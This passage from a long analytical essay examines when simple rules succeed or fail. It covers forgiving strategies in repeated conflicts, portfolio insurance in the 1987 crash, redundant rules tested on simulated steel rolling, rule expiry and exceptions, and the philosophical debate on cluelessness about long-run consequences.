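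A more forgiving version, generous tit-for-tat, ignores a raid with probability $g$. If $\varepsilon$ is the error rate, each crew stays out in a long-run share of seasons equal to

$$x=\frac{q}{q+\varepsilon},\qquad q=g(1-\varepsilon)+(1-g)\varepsilon$$

With a 1% error rate, the crews stay out half the time if they never forgive, 92% of the time if they forgive one raid in ten, and 97% if they forgive one in three. They can't safely forgive much more often than that. A deliberate raid gains a crew 2. If it then behaves well, it loses 3 when the other crew retaliates, which happens with probability $1-g$, where $g$ is the chance of forgiveness. Raiding therefore brings a net gain on average when $2>3(1-g)$, which means $g$ is above one third.

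Other variants have different weaknesses. Under tit-for-two-tats, a crew retaliates only after two raids in a row, so a single mistake does no further damage. But the other crew can raid every other season without punishment and average 4. Under contrite tit-for-tat, a crew that raided by mistake accepts one retaliation without answering it. This ends the feud quickly if A knows it crossed the line, but not if B only thought it saw A's boats there.

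Retaliation can also escalate. If each side overestimates the damage it suffered by 10% and inflicts that much in return, the damage is more than ten times as large after 25 exchanges. If each side inflicts only 90% of the damage it suffered, the damage shrinks to 7% of the original. None of these variants is enough when a single retaliation would be a catastrophe, because a side that forgives only some of the time still retaliates the rest of the time.

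### Everyone selling at once

Some rules protect a single user but fail when many people adopt them. In the 1980s, American pension funds bought portfolio insurance, a service that used a computer model to decide how much of a fund to hold in shares at each level of the market. When prices fell, the fund sold shares or, more often, index futures, which are contracts tied to the price of a group of shares.

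In a simplified version, a manager wants to keep a $100 million fund from ever falling below $80 million. The rule is to hold shares worth three times the difference between the fund's value and $80 million, and to keep the rest in cash, so the manager starts with $60 million in shares. If shares fall by 10%, the holding is worth $54 million and the fund $94 million. The rule now allows only $42 million in shares, so the manager must sell $12 million, however cheap the shares have become.

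Suppose that each 1% fall in prices makes insured funds sell enough to push prices down by a further $k$%. An initial fall of $d$ then becomes

$$d(1+k+k^2+\cdots)=\frac{d}{1-k}$$

In stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a task force member put the value of the shares hedged this way at $60 billion to $90 billion. If every $10 billion insured added 0.1 to $k$ (an invented figure), a 5% fall would grow to 5.6% with $10 billion insured and to 20% with $75 billion. Someone who tested the rule on one fund, or even on $10 billion of funds, would see almost none of this extra fall.

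On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by 22.6%, its largest one-day fall. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) concluded that bad trade figures and a bill to end tax benefits for financing corporate takeovers started the decline, which set off "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds. Three insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares that day, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Other traders sold because they expected the insurers to sell more. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between the futures and stock markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

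The task force also found that insured pension funds had typically put more money into shares during the preceding boom, because they expected they could sell quickly. A fund that raises its holding in shares from 50% to 70% of its assets, and then can't sell in time, loses 15.8% instead of 11.3% when the market falls by 22.6%. The sellers had relied on what the task force called an "illusion of liquidity", since there were enough buyers for a few of them but not for all of them at once.

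Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, disputed this account. The CFTC's *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) accepted that hedging by institutions made up 10% to 30% of trading in the main index future on the worst days. But the heaviest hedging did not coincide with the weakest prices, and arbitrageurs' share sales were only about 6% of the stock exchange's volume on 19 October. Prices also did not recover after arbitrage had almost stopped. The staff blamed a massive change in investors' perceptions, and fund managers told the CFTC they would have sold shares directly if they had been unable to use futures.

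This evidence is stronger against the claim that portfolio insurance caused the whole fall than against the claim that it sped up the fall. Traders who expect the insurers to sell will sell before them, so the two kinds of selling need not both peak when prices fall fastest. The lack of a recovery suggests that many investors thought shares had been too expensive, but it does little to explain why prices fell so far in one day. The CFTC also had a stake in the reputation of the markets it regulated.

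Later accounts mostly take a middle position. *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, blamed a combination of economic, political, psychological and trading factors. Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* says that portfolio insurance accelerated the crash. The Boston Fed's *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) said that perhaps the most widely held theory was a cascade between portfolio insurers and arbitrageurs.

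Evidence from both sides shows how weak the protection was. According to the CFTC, many firms using portfolio insurance abandoned it or sold less than it required. The financial system escaped ruin because no clearing house failed, but the task force thought the danger serious enough to recommend circuit breakers, such as price limits and coordinated trading halts. A halt gives buyers time to arrive, but it is another rule that everyone knows about, so investors who expect one may hurry to sell before it starts.

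### Keeping more than one rule

If any single rule can fail, one remedy is to keep several that fail in different circumstances. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, tested this on simulated steel rolling, in which a mill squeezes a hot slab thinner over several passes. They had a language model write short programs that set how hard to squeeze, how long to wait and how fast to roll. Using 81 ordinary jobs, they chose the best single program and a portfolio of four from the same pool. Then they tried both on 42 jobs outside that range, such as jobs with thicker slabs or thinner targets.

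The program that did best on ordinary jobs failed to finish five of the 42, while a much cruder rule that the researchers had written by hand failed on two. The portfolio failed on one, and a portfolio of four from a larger pool finished all 42.

One of the failures happened because a slab was 15 millionths of a millimetre too thick to finish in one pass. The slab was 5.400015 mm thick, the target was 2 mm, and the mill could remove at most 3.4 mm per pass. Instead of making its finishing pass, the program set a reduction of 0.5 mm, which the simulator treated as no pass because it was below 1 mm. The slab stayed the same thickness, so the program repeated the same command until time ran out. It met every safety requirement, because those requirements only stopped it from squeezing the slab too much and didn't require it to make progress.

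The portfolio did better only because the simulator could run all four programs on each new job and keep the best result. This took little time, and the choice was reliable because the same simulator also decided which programs had succeeded. The simulated physics stayed the same when the jobs changed. In a real mill, the simulator might be wrong about an unusual slab, and in the bay, an authority with four fishing rules would need a model of the stock to choose among them. A portfolio that depends on such a model loses much of the advantage of simple rules. The study also covers only one process, and its failures were unfinished slabs, not disasters.

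Rules can be combined without a simulator. Suppose three warning rules each miss 10% of collapses and each close the bay needlessly in 10% of good years, independently of one another. If any one of them can close the bay, the authority misses only 0.1% of collapses but closes the bay in 27% of good years. If two must agree, both figures are 2.8%. But if all three use the same faulty survey, they can miss the same 10% of collapses. To keep warnings independent, thezvi suggests three volcano institutes that don't talk to each other. He also suggests occasionally planting a strange smell near the volcano to see whether anyone reports it. Such drills would expose advisers who never look, but they can test only for signs somebody has thought of.

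A crew or a mill can also switch rules when the current one visibly stops working. Siboni and colleagues' program could have switched to another rule after two passes with no change in thickness. This works for a stalled slab because nothing is lost in the meantime, but it is too late once a fish stock has collapsed.

### Expiry dates and exceptions

An expiry date forces people to look at a rule again even when nothing seems wrong. Suppose conditions change without warning at a rate of $h$ times a year, a rule that no longer fits costs $S$ a year, and each review costs $R$ and always detects a change. With a review every $T$ years, the average yearly cost is about

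$$\frac{R}{T}+\frac{hST}{2}$$

which is lowest when $T=\sqrt{2R/(hS)}$. If a review costs £100,000, conditions change once in 20 years and an outdated rule costs £1 million a year, the authority should review it every two years.

The calculation assumes that the damage builds up gradually. If an outdated rule can destroy the stock in one season, even a yearly review may come too late. It would be better to review the rule whenever something it relies on, such as the water temperature, moves outside the range in which the rule was tested. A new test may still be necessary, since a population ceiling that once prevented crashes can become useless if the counts grow less accurate. The authority must also decide what happens if nobody renews the rule in time. If boats can take any amount once a fishing limit lapses, crews who want to fish more have a reason to delay the review.

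Exception clauses cover cases where following the rule would plainly do harm. But reasonable exceptions add up. If ten exceptions each apply independently to 10% of closures, together they cancel about 65% of them. People who already obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose will also look for ways to qualify for exceptions.

An exception is most dangerous when it tends to apply at the same time as the threat. Suppose the authority lifts a closure whenever the crews are in financial hardship, and they are in hardship in 10% of ordinary years. Catches have usually been poor when the stock is low, so the crews may be in hardship in 80% of the years when the bay should close, and the exception would cancel the closure in all of those years.

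Limiting the size of an exception is safer than trying to predict how often people will use it. During a closure, the authority could let crews in hardship catch up to 1% of the surveyed stock each year. If the stock otherwise neither grew nor shrank, ten such years would reduce it by less than 10%. If the survey counted twice as many fish as there were, the crews would be taking 2% a year, or about 18% over the decade. That loss could collapse a stock already close to its tipping point, so the authority would also need to set a lower stock level, below which no exception applied.

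## Whether simple rules help when consequences cannot be imagined

A lower stock level or a limit on exceptions can protect the bay because the authority knows what it is afraid of. Other choices have consequences that nobody has imagined, and those consequences may matter most. Philosophers call people clueless when they have no adequate basis for judging which option has the better overall consequences. Some think it is then sensible to follow a simple rule. Others reply that people who can't foresee the effects of their actions can't foresee the effects of following a rule either.

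### Helping a stranger across the road

In her 2016 philosophy paper *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves imagines stopping on her way home to help an old lady across the road. The stop delays both of them, and they then delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and even a few seconds' delay will almost certainly change which child they conceive. That child will do things that another child would not have done, and so will the child's descendants. Together, these effects matter far more than helping one person cross the road.

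The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that an action's later effects soon die away like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that an action changes the identities of more people with each generation. The good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out. If 10,000 later effects are each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total typically ends up about 80 units from zero. With a million effects, it is about 800. Greaves therefore accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% sure that helping will turn out better than walking on.

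But she can still compare the expected values. Helping might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking on. If she gives these two possibilities the same probability, they cancel out, and helping has the higher expected value because it gets the old lady safely across.

This argument relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when no evidence favours any of them. James Lenman, who pressed the problem of cluelessness in 2000, rejects the principle because it can contradict itself. Suppose somebody is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know nothing about its colour. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the chance of red is a half, but if they are ten colours, including red, it is a tenth. Greaves thinks the principle causes much less trouble in cases like the old lady's. One reason to agree is that the two stories about the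 tyrant are mirror images, so it is hard to see why anyone would think one more likely.

### When there are different reasons on each side

Greaves calls the old lady's case simple cluelessness. In what she calls complex cluelessness, people have some reason to think the unforeseeable effects of one action will tend to be better than those of another, some reason to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

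Paying for bed nets to prevent malaria may be an example. The nets save children's lives, and they may also affect how fast a population and its economy grow. Faster growth could make people richer and better able to deal with disasters, but it could also bring dangerous technologies sooner and lead people to keep more animals in factory farms. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued in 2020 that nobody can say whether such donations make human extinction more or less likely.

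The principle of indifference doesn't help here, because the reasons on the two sides are different and nothing shows that they balance exactly. If two charities had exactly the same expected value and one then found a way to save one more life, it would be the better choice. But if reasonable estimates of the difference between them range from −1,000 to +1,000 lives, one more life changes the range to −999 to +1,001, which still doesn't show which charity is better. Complex cluelessness can therefore persist after a small foreseeable benefit that would be enough to settle the old lady's case.

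The line between the two kinds of cluelessness may not be sharp. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. Helping the old lady might also encourage onlookers to be kind to strangers, which is a systematic effect.

### Judging the procedure instead of the act

In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) argue that clueless people can often decide rationally by following heuristics. They start from the view that most of an option's expected value usually comes from its effects on the long-term future. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, which is $10^{-8}$ multiplied by $10^{16}$ future people.

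If this view is right, even deciding whether to get up early raises two problems. Someone who gets up early may write more, and one of her students may govern a country. She has no idea whether the long-run effects will be good or bad, so it is unclear how she could be justified in choosing either option. Thorstad and Mogensen call this decision paralysis. To assess the options properly, she would also have to consider a huge number of possibilities, including whether her work might speed up the settlement of other planets in the 24th century. They call this decision-making demandingness.

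"Heuristics for Clueless Agents" rejects existing solutions to the problem of making decisions without knowing their long-run effects, and instead distinguishes between substantive and procedural rationality. Substantive rationality concerns whether an act is the right one, and procedural rationality concerns whether the person chose it in a sensible way. A chess player with ten seconds left may decide sensibly and still miss the best move. Similarly, a heuristic that simplifies or ignores long-run effects could be a rational way to decide, even if those effects matter most.

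Whether it is rational to follow a simple rule depends on the problem. Thorstad and Mogensen argue this partly from limits of time and attention, and partly from the trade-off between bias and variance, which can favour a method that ignores weak evidence. By this reasoning, a heuristic suits problems where deliberation is slow and seldom improves the answer, and where the evidence is scarce and noisy. Suppose a month of research into the effects of getting up early would raise the chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 50.01%. Few people would think it irrational to skip the research and get up when the alarm rings.

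Karlan (2020) argues that ideally rational advisors would tell ordinary people to reason with heuristics instead of more complicated ideal rules.

These arguments address demandingness better than paralysis. Nobody can reasonably be expected to do a month of research before making an everyday decision. But "always get up early" and "always sleep in" are equally easy to follow, so low effort can't be a reason to choose one over the other. That choice requires some reason to think that one rule leads to better results.

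### Karnofsky's case for common-sense norms

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, offers such a reason in "Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking". In sequence thinking, a person acts on the conclusion of a single chain of reasoning. In cluster thinking, she uses several models of the world and limits the weight of each according to how likely it is to have missed something important. Karnofsky expects that correcting for missed factors will usually bring a surprising conclusion closer to the ordinary view.

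Suppose a fundraiser is deciding whether to deceive her donors. One estimate is that the extra money would prevent a disaster, which she values at +1,000,000. She also considers how donors react to lies, how similar frauds have ended, and what common-sense morality recommends, and scores each at −10. If she adds the four numbers, the first outweighs the rest and she deceives the donors. If she first limits each number to between −20 and +20, the total is −10 and she tells the truth.

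Like the apprentice's floor on probabilities, the limit reduces the harm from a bad model, but it also makes her ignore the calculation when it is right. If her three reasons against lying all come from the same few scandals, she has counted the same evidence three times.

Karnofsky also appeals to experience. He writes that obeying common-sense norms, such as the norm that ends don't justify the means, often seems to lead to unexpected good outcomes, and breaking them to unexpected bad ones. He claims that norms help with factors nobody has considered, even when the reasoning is honest, whereas Yudkowsky argues that people should distrust their own reasoning in the moment.

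### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that neither heuristics nor calculations can guide people whose aim is to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time. He calls this aim impartial altruism, and his argument has three premises:

1. To prefer an action on these grounds, a person needs a reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
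2. If her picture of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no reason to expect that the idealised version would rank either action higher, or that it would rank them equally.
3. Everyone's picture of the total consequences is that coarse, for any two actions.

It follows that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one action to another, though other values still can. DiGiovanni mentions rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion. The fundraiser may therefore still have a good reason not to lie, but it would be that lying is wrong rather than that honesty leads to better results over the next million years.

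Unawareness here includes both consequences that nobody has thought of and possible futures that people can name but don't know enough about to judge. For example, "humans settle other planets" could describe a wonderful future or a terrible one.

DiGiovanni rejects the natural reply that unknown consequences cancel out, as in the old lady's case. He argues that learning about one consequence changes what people should expect of the rest. Suppose the conservationist who wants to release a moth discovers that it also eats native plants. More bad surprises may be coming, or she may have already found the worst one. He sees no reason to think that such considerations balance exactly.

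He gives a numerical example of how an action with good aims can still have an unclear result. The example has three possible long-run futures, each with a range of reasonable values.

| Future | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 70 | 75 |
| Rogue (AI has taken control from humans) | 40 | 65 |
| Malevolent | 0 | 30 |

Suppose an intervention moves ten percentage points of probability from the rogue future to the benevolent one, and one point from the rogue future to the malevolent one. With the most favourable values for the three futures, the gain is $0.10\times(75-40)+0.01\times(30-40)=3.4$. With the least favourable, it is $0.10\times(70-65)+0.01\times(0-65)=-0.15$. The intervention could therefore do harm overall, even though it is ten times as likely to bring about the better change as the worse one.

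### Three objections to relying on heuristics

Many people defend a heuristic by pointing to its record. The essayist Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who could not have foreseen the modern world but might still have guessed correctly that peace, philosophical reflection and cooperative institutions were worth promoting. Tomasik suggests that they may also be worth promoting today.

DiGiovanni replies that success on a small problem may not carry over to a vast one. Human welfare over the past two centuries depended on economic, social and biological forces that people partly understood, but the welfare of everyone who will ever live may depend on quite different forces. The record also looks worse if farm animals are counted, because peace and prosperity helped factory farming to spread. How good the record looks also depends on the goal, since someone in 1800 who wanted to save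 souls might have considered modern philosophy a disaster.

Past success could still be weak evidence, but DiGiovanni argues that it isn't enough to decide, because there are many other considerations that nobody knows how to weigh. Adding weak evidence to these is like adding one life to a range of −1,000 to +1,000, which still leaves it unclear whether lives would be lost or saved overall.

In *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, DiGiovanni also rejects the argument from overfitting, saying that the bias-variance trade-off is irrelevant when the model itself is wrong. This is a little too strong, since a curve of the wrong shape predicted better than a more flexible one in Gigerenzer and Brighton's temperature test. But nobody can test a heuristic on a sample of distant futures, so DiGiovanni's objection holds for the choices he discusses.

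Another defence, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that simple arguments are more robust because they have fewer steps that could be wrong. Economic progress, for example, may be good for general reasons that hold even if our picture of the future is badly mistaken. DiGiovanni agrees that an effect is less likely to occur if it depends on more steps, but he argues that we can ignore the longer chains of effects only if they cancel out or their total weight is small.

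Suppose each step in an argument is 80% reliable, and every effect leads to two further effects of the same size. Each three-step effect then has a probability of only about 51%, but there are eight of them, so their combined weight is about 4.1, compared with 1.6 for the two one-step effects. Longer chains would matter less only if the number of effects grew by less than 25% at each step. In a simple case like turning off a tap, most later effects may be negligible, but this is much harder to show for economic growth.

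### What "performs well" could mean

In "Winning isn't enough", Clifton and DiGiovanni ask what it means for a decision procedure to perform well when nobody will ever observe its most important results. It could mean that the procedure never leads people to take a series of actions certain to leave them worse off than another series would. This requirement rules out very little. Clifton and DiGiovanni point out that even people who refuse to give precise probabilities can satisfy it, so a donor can't use it to decide whether to buy bed nets.

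A procedure might also perform well in the sense that its results approach the best possible as people learn from repeated attempts. But this works only if they can see the results and try again after a mistake, which a city that builds one flood wall can't do.

"Performs well" might also mean that a procedure has worked in the past. Clifton and DiGiovanni accept this as evidence only when similar causes are at work in the new case. People who rely on gut feeling are fairly good at judging character but poor at picking shares, and psychology helps explain why. The record alone doesn't show which of these tasks is more like judging the far future.

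Finally, a procedure might seem to perform well because it recommends what people already think is right. Clifton and DiGiovanni find this a puzzling defence of a procedure meant to produce good consequences, since the question is whether following people's intuitions leads to those consequences.

They conclude that people also need principles whose justification doesn't depend on performance, such as giving less weight to more complicated hypotheses. They favour suspending judgement when such principles don't settle a question. This doesn't undermine the evidence about fish stocks or bank failures, where researchers could count the collapses, but it does limit how widely that evidence applies.

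### The replies of 2026

In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to use evidence to do the most good, held a competition for essays that challenged the argument from unawareness. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports 76 entries. The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, awarded three prizes but withheld a larger one of up to $50,000 because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. Their decision is weak evidence that the argument is sound, since DiGiovanni had written it and Clifton had worked on it with him.

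Michael Dickens objects that the argument would also apply to everyday choices, since someone eating a sandwich is unaware of some possible consequences too. DiGiovanni had answered that people understand roughly how sandwiches affect them and have eaten many without harm. Dickens replies that this understanding cannot include dangers nobody has imagined, and that nobody has eaten this particular sandwich before. He thinks that if people can still choose lunch sensibly, they can also act on their best guess about the far future.

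DiGiovanni thinks there is a principled difference between the sandwich and the far future. On this view, two actions cannot be compared when the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. All reasonable ways of filling them in agree about the sandwich, at least for its immediate effects, but they disagree about the far future. Dickens asks how anyone knows this, since nobody has checked every reasonable way of modelling the sandwich.

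Dickens also argues that forecasting difficulty is a matter of degree. Dice rolls are highly predictable in the long run, political events somewhat predictable, and the distant future barely predictable, but he sees no point at which forecasts become impossible. DiGiovanni says nobody has evidence that good political forecasters are also good at predicting the far future. Dickens answers that, by the same standard, their success up to 2025 would be no evidence that they can predict events in 2027.

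People can check forecasts for 2027 in 2027 and learn how quickly accuracy declines over a few years, but they can't do this for forecasts about the next million years. Dickens is right that there need not be a sharp boundary, but a gradual decline can still leave a forecaster without useful predictions, as it does after 20 weeks in the chaotic pond.

He also argues for best guesses by noting that mathematicians often suspect a statement is true before they can prove it, so people can have good reasons that they can't yet state. That is true, but a mathematician has spent years seeing which of her hunches turned out to be right, while a donor gets no such feedback about effects in the distant future.

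Dickens considers whether unknown effects cancel out by imagining two hidden piles of heavy objects. He has reasons to think each pile is the heavier one, so he treats their weights as equal in expectation. If the owner then takes an object from the left pile and it is a pebble, he thinks this is slight evidence about which pile is heavier. A commenter suggests a better test, in which a light wind blows dust from one pile to the other. Anyone who then bets on the pile that gained the dust must already have assumed that all the stronger reasons balanced exactly. Dickens and DiGiovanni disagree about whether that assumption is reasonable.

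Ben West's entry, *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, compares unawareness to chess. A move that wins a pawn may look good until the player notices that it loses a more valuable piece. Chess engines estimate how likely a deeper search is to change their choice, and stop searching when the chance is low enough.

How well today's verdict predicts later ones depends heavily on the rate of reversals. If every deeper look reverses the verdict 20% of the time, today's verdict has only a 50.3% chance of agreeing with the verdict ten looks later. If the rate starts at 20% but halves with each look, today's verdict has about a 70% chance of agreeing with the final one. Altruists could measure this rate, but they lack the fixed rules and finished games that make the estimate reliable in chess. DiGiovanni suggests a similar project that would test forecasting methods in fields where people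 have discovered important new considerations at different rates.

Magnus Vinding, whose essay shared second place, objects to calling two actions incomparable just because one reasonable estimate disagrees with the rest. In DiGiovanni's example the gain ranges from −0.15 to 3.4, so nearly the whole range is positive. Vinding proposes degrees of preference instead. A version of his formula divides the midpoint of this range, 1.625, by half its width, 1.775, which gives 0.92. A result of 1 or more would mean that no estimate shows a loss. Clifton doubts that this will help much in practice, because nobody can say where the range of reasonable estimates begins and ends.

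Elliott Thornley argues in his winning essay that people can rule out some actions even if they accept imprecise probabilities. Suppose there are two reasonable sets of probabilities. Action A has an expected value of 10 under the first set and 0 under the second, action B has the reverse, and action C has 4 under both. C is not the best choice under either set, and choosing between A and B by coin toss has an expected value of 5 under both, which is higher than C's. Thornley therefore argues that altruists should avoid actions like C and choose one that is best under at least one reasonable set of probabilities.

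This could count against cautious rules, which are often never the best choice but never a terrible one. That depends on what the numbers represent. If they already give enough weight to catastrophes, the coin toss is better than C. If they are expected incomes and an income of 0 means ruin, C may be the only safe choice. Aldred and Tremlett quote Clifton's related worry that an action that is best under one set of probabilities may look terrible under another.

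One could also carry on as before. Toby Crisford's *A case for ignoring unawareness* defends this on practical grounds, but notes that it is unclear what "ignoring" unawareness means. It could mean buying bed nets and forgetting about the far future, or considering as many strange long-run possibilities as one can think of.

### Setting aside what nobody can assess

Another proposal, which philosophers call bracketing, is to base decisions only on effects people can assess. Suppose a donor knows that bed nets save lives soon but has no idea whether their other effects are good or bad overall. She then has a reason to buy the nets and no clear reason not to. Bracketing assumes only that the other effects give her no usable reason, not that they cancel out. DiGiovanni thinks anyone who accepts bracketing should probably concentrate on helping people in the near future.

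This would be a simple rule with a better justification than saving effort, but people can divide up the effects in different ways. The donor could say that she is sure about the lives saved and clueless about everything else. Or she could say that the donation might raise the risk of extinction, making one particular future with an enormous number of happy people less likely, and that she is clueless about everything else. Under the second division, bracketing implies that she should not donate. Its supporters need to explain why the first division is the right one.

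Bottom-up and top-down bracketing can lead to opposite choices. Suppose closing a road would certainly delay Ann and would clearly prevent some accidents overall, but nobody can say whether it would help or harm any other particular person. In bottom-up bracketing, people first ask how the choice affects each individual and ignore everyone for whom they can't tell, so only Ann counts and the road stays open. In top-down bracketing, they look for the largest group for which they can assess the total effect, so they count the prevented accidents and close the road.

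The other essay that shared second place defends the bottom-up version, arguing that altruistic reasons come from individual people. DiGiovanni found this fairly persuasive but doubts it will give much guidance. Bed nets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and nobody knows how to weigh these effects.

Any such rule must also handle easy cases. *Announcing cluelessness critiques competition* quotes a judge who says that, on any plausible moral view, people should save two drowning children rather than one, all else being equal. Supporters of a limited concern for consequences need to explain why the number of children counts but the unknown effects of saving them do not.

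### A sandwich and a school

Suppose a woman who only wants lunch is deciding whether to eat a sandwich. If people have eaten 1,000 similar sandwiches without serious harm, the chance that the next one will cause such harm is probably below 0.3%. This limit covers dangers nobody has imagined if they were also present in the earlier sandwiches, but it doesn't cover a new danger, such as poison in the bread. Dickens is therefore right that she can't rule out every surprise, but DiGiovanni is right that she has good evidence about how often surprises occur, so eating what has been safe before is a sensible rule for her.

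If she instead wants to do what is best for everyone who will ever live, the same sandwich is a much harder choice. Lunch may delay her by a few minutes and change which children other people conceive, but as in the old lady's case, those effects give her no reason to prefer either option. But if the sandwich contains chicken, buying it may support factory farming and affect how people treat animals in the future. Whether a choice is an everyday or a long-run one therefore depends more on the person's aim than on the size of the act.

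Suppose a donor who wants to improve the next 10,000 years is considering paying for a school. The rule "support what has helped people before" favours the school and saves her endless calculation, which is what Thorstad and Mogensen want from a heuristic. There is also good evidence that schooling helps pupils during their lives. Marc Moffett, another shortlisted writer, suggests that the benefits may last because people who can read can go on learning, notice mistakes and teach their children, and because even selfish people try to avoid the worst outcomes.

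A commenter objects that education could just as well help people to develop dangerous technologies or to farm animals on other planets. Moffett replies that schools can teach humility and awareness of bias, which should make good effects more likely. This gives her some reason for optimism, but nobody has observed a school's effects over 10,000 years, and a few generations of evidence can't show whether the good effects outweigh the bad.

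The donor could reasonably pay for the school on any of these views. Dickens would accept her best guess that it will do good, someone who brackets would count the benefit to the pupils, and DiGiovanni would allow her to act out of compassion for them. The views lead to different responses if somebody calculates that the school will raise the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. On Dickens's view, she has to include this in her best guess, and with $10^{16}$ future people at stake, it amounts to an expected loss of 10,000 lives. Karnofsky's method would limit how much one such calculation could count. Someone who brackets would set it aside unless they thought they could assess that effect too.

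A donor might try to avoid the problem by following a rule never to do anything irreversible, and save her money until she knows more. DiGiovanni points out that saving also has unknown effects. Other donors might copy her and miss an urgent chance to do good. The rule protects her only from steps she can recognise as irreversible, and waiting may be irreversible without her recognising it.
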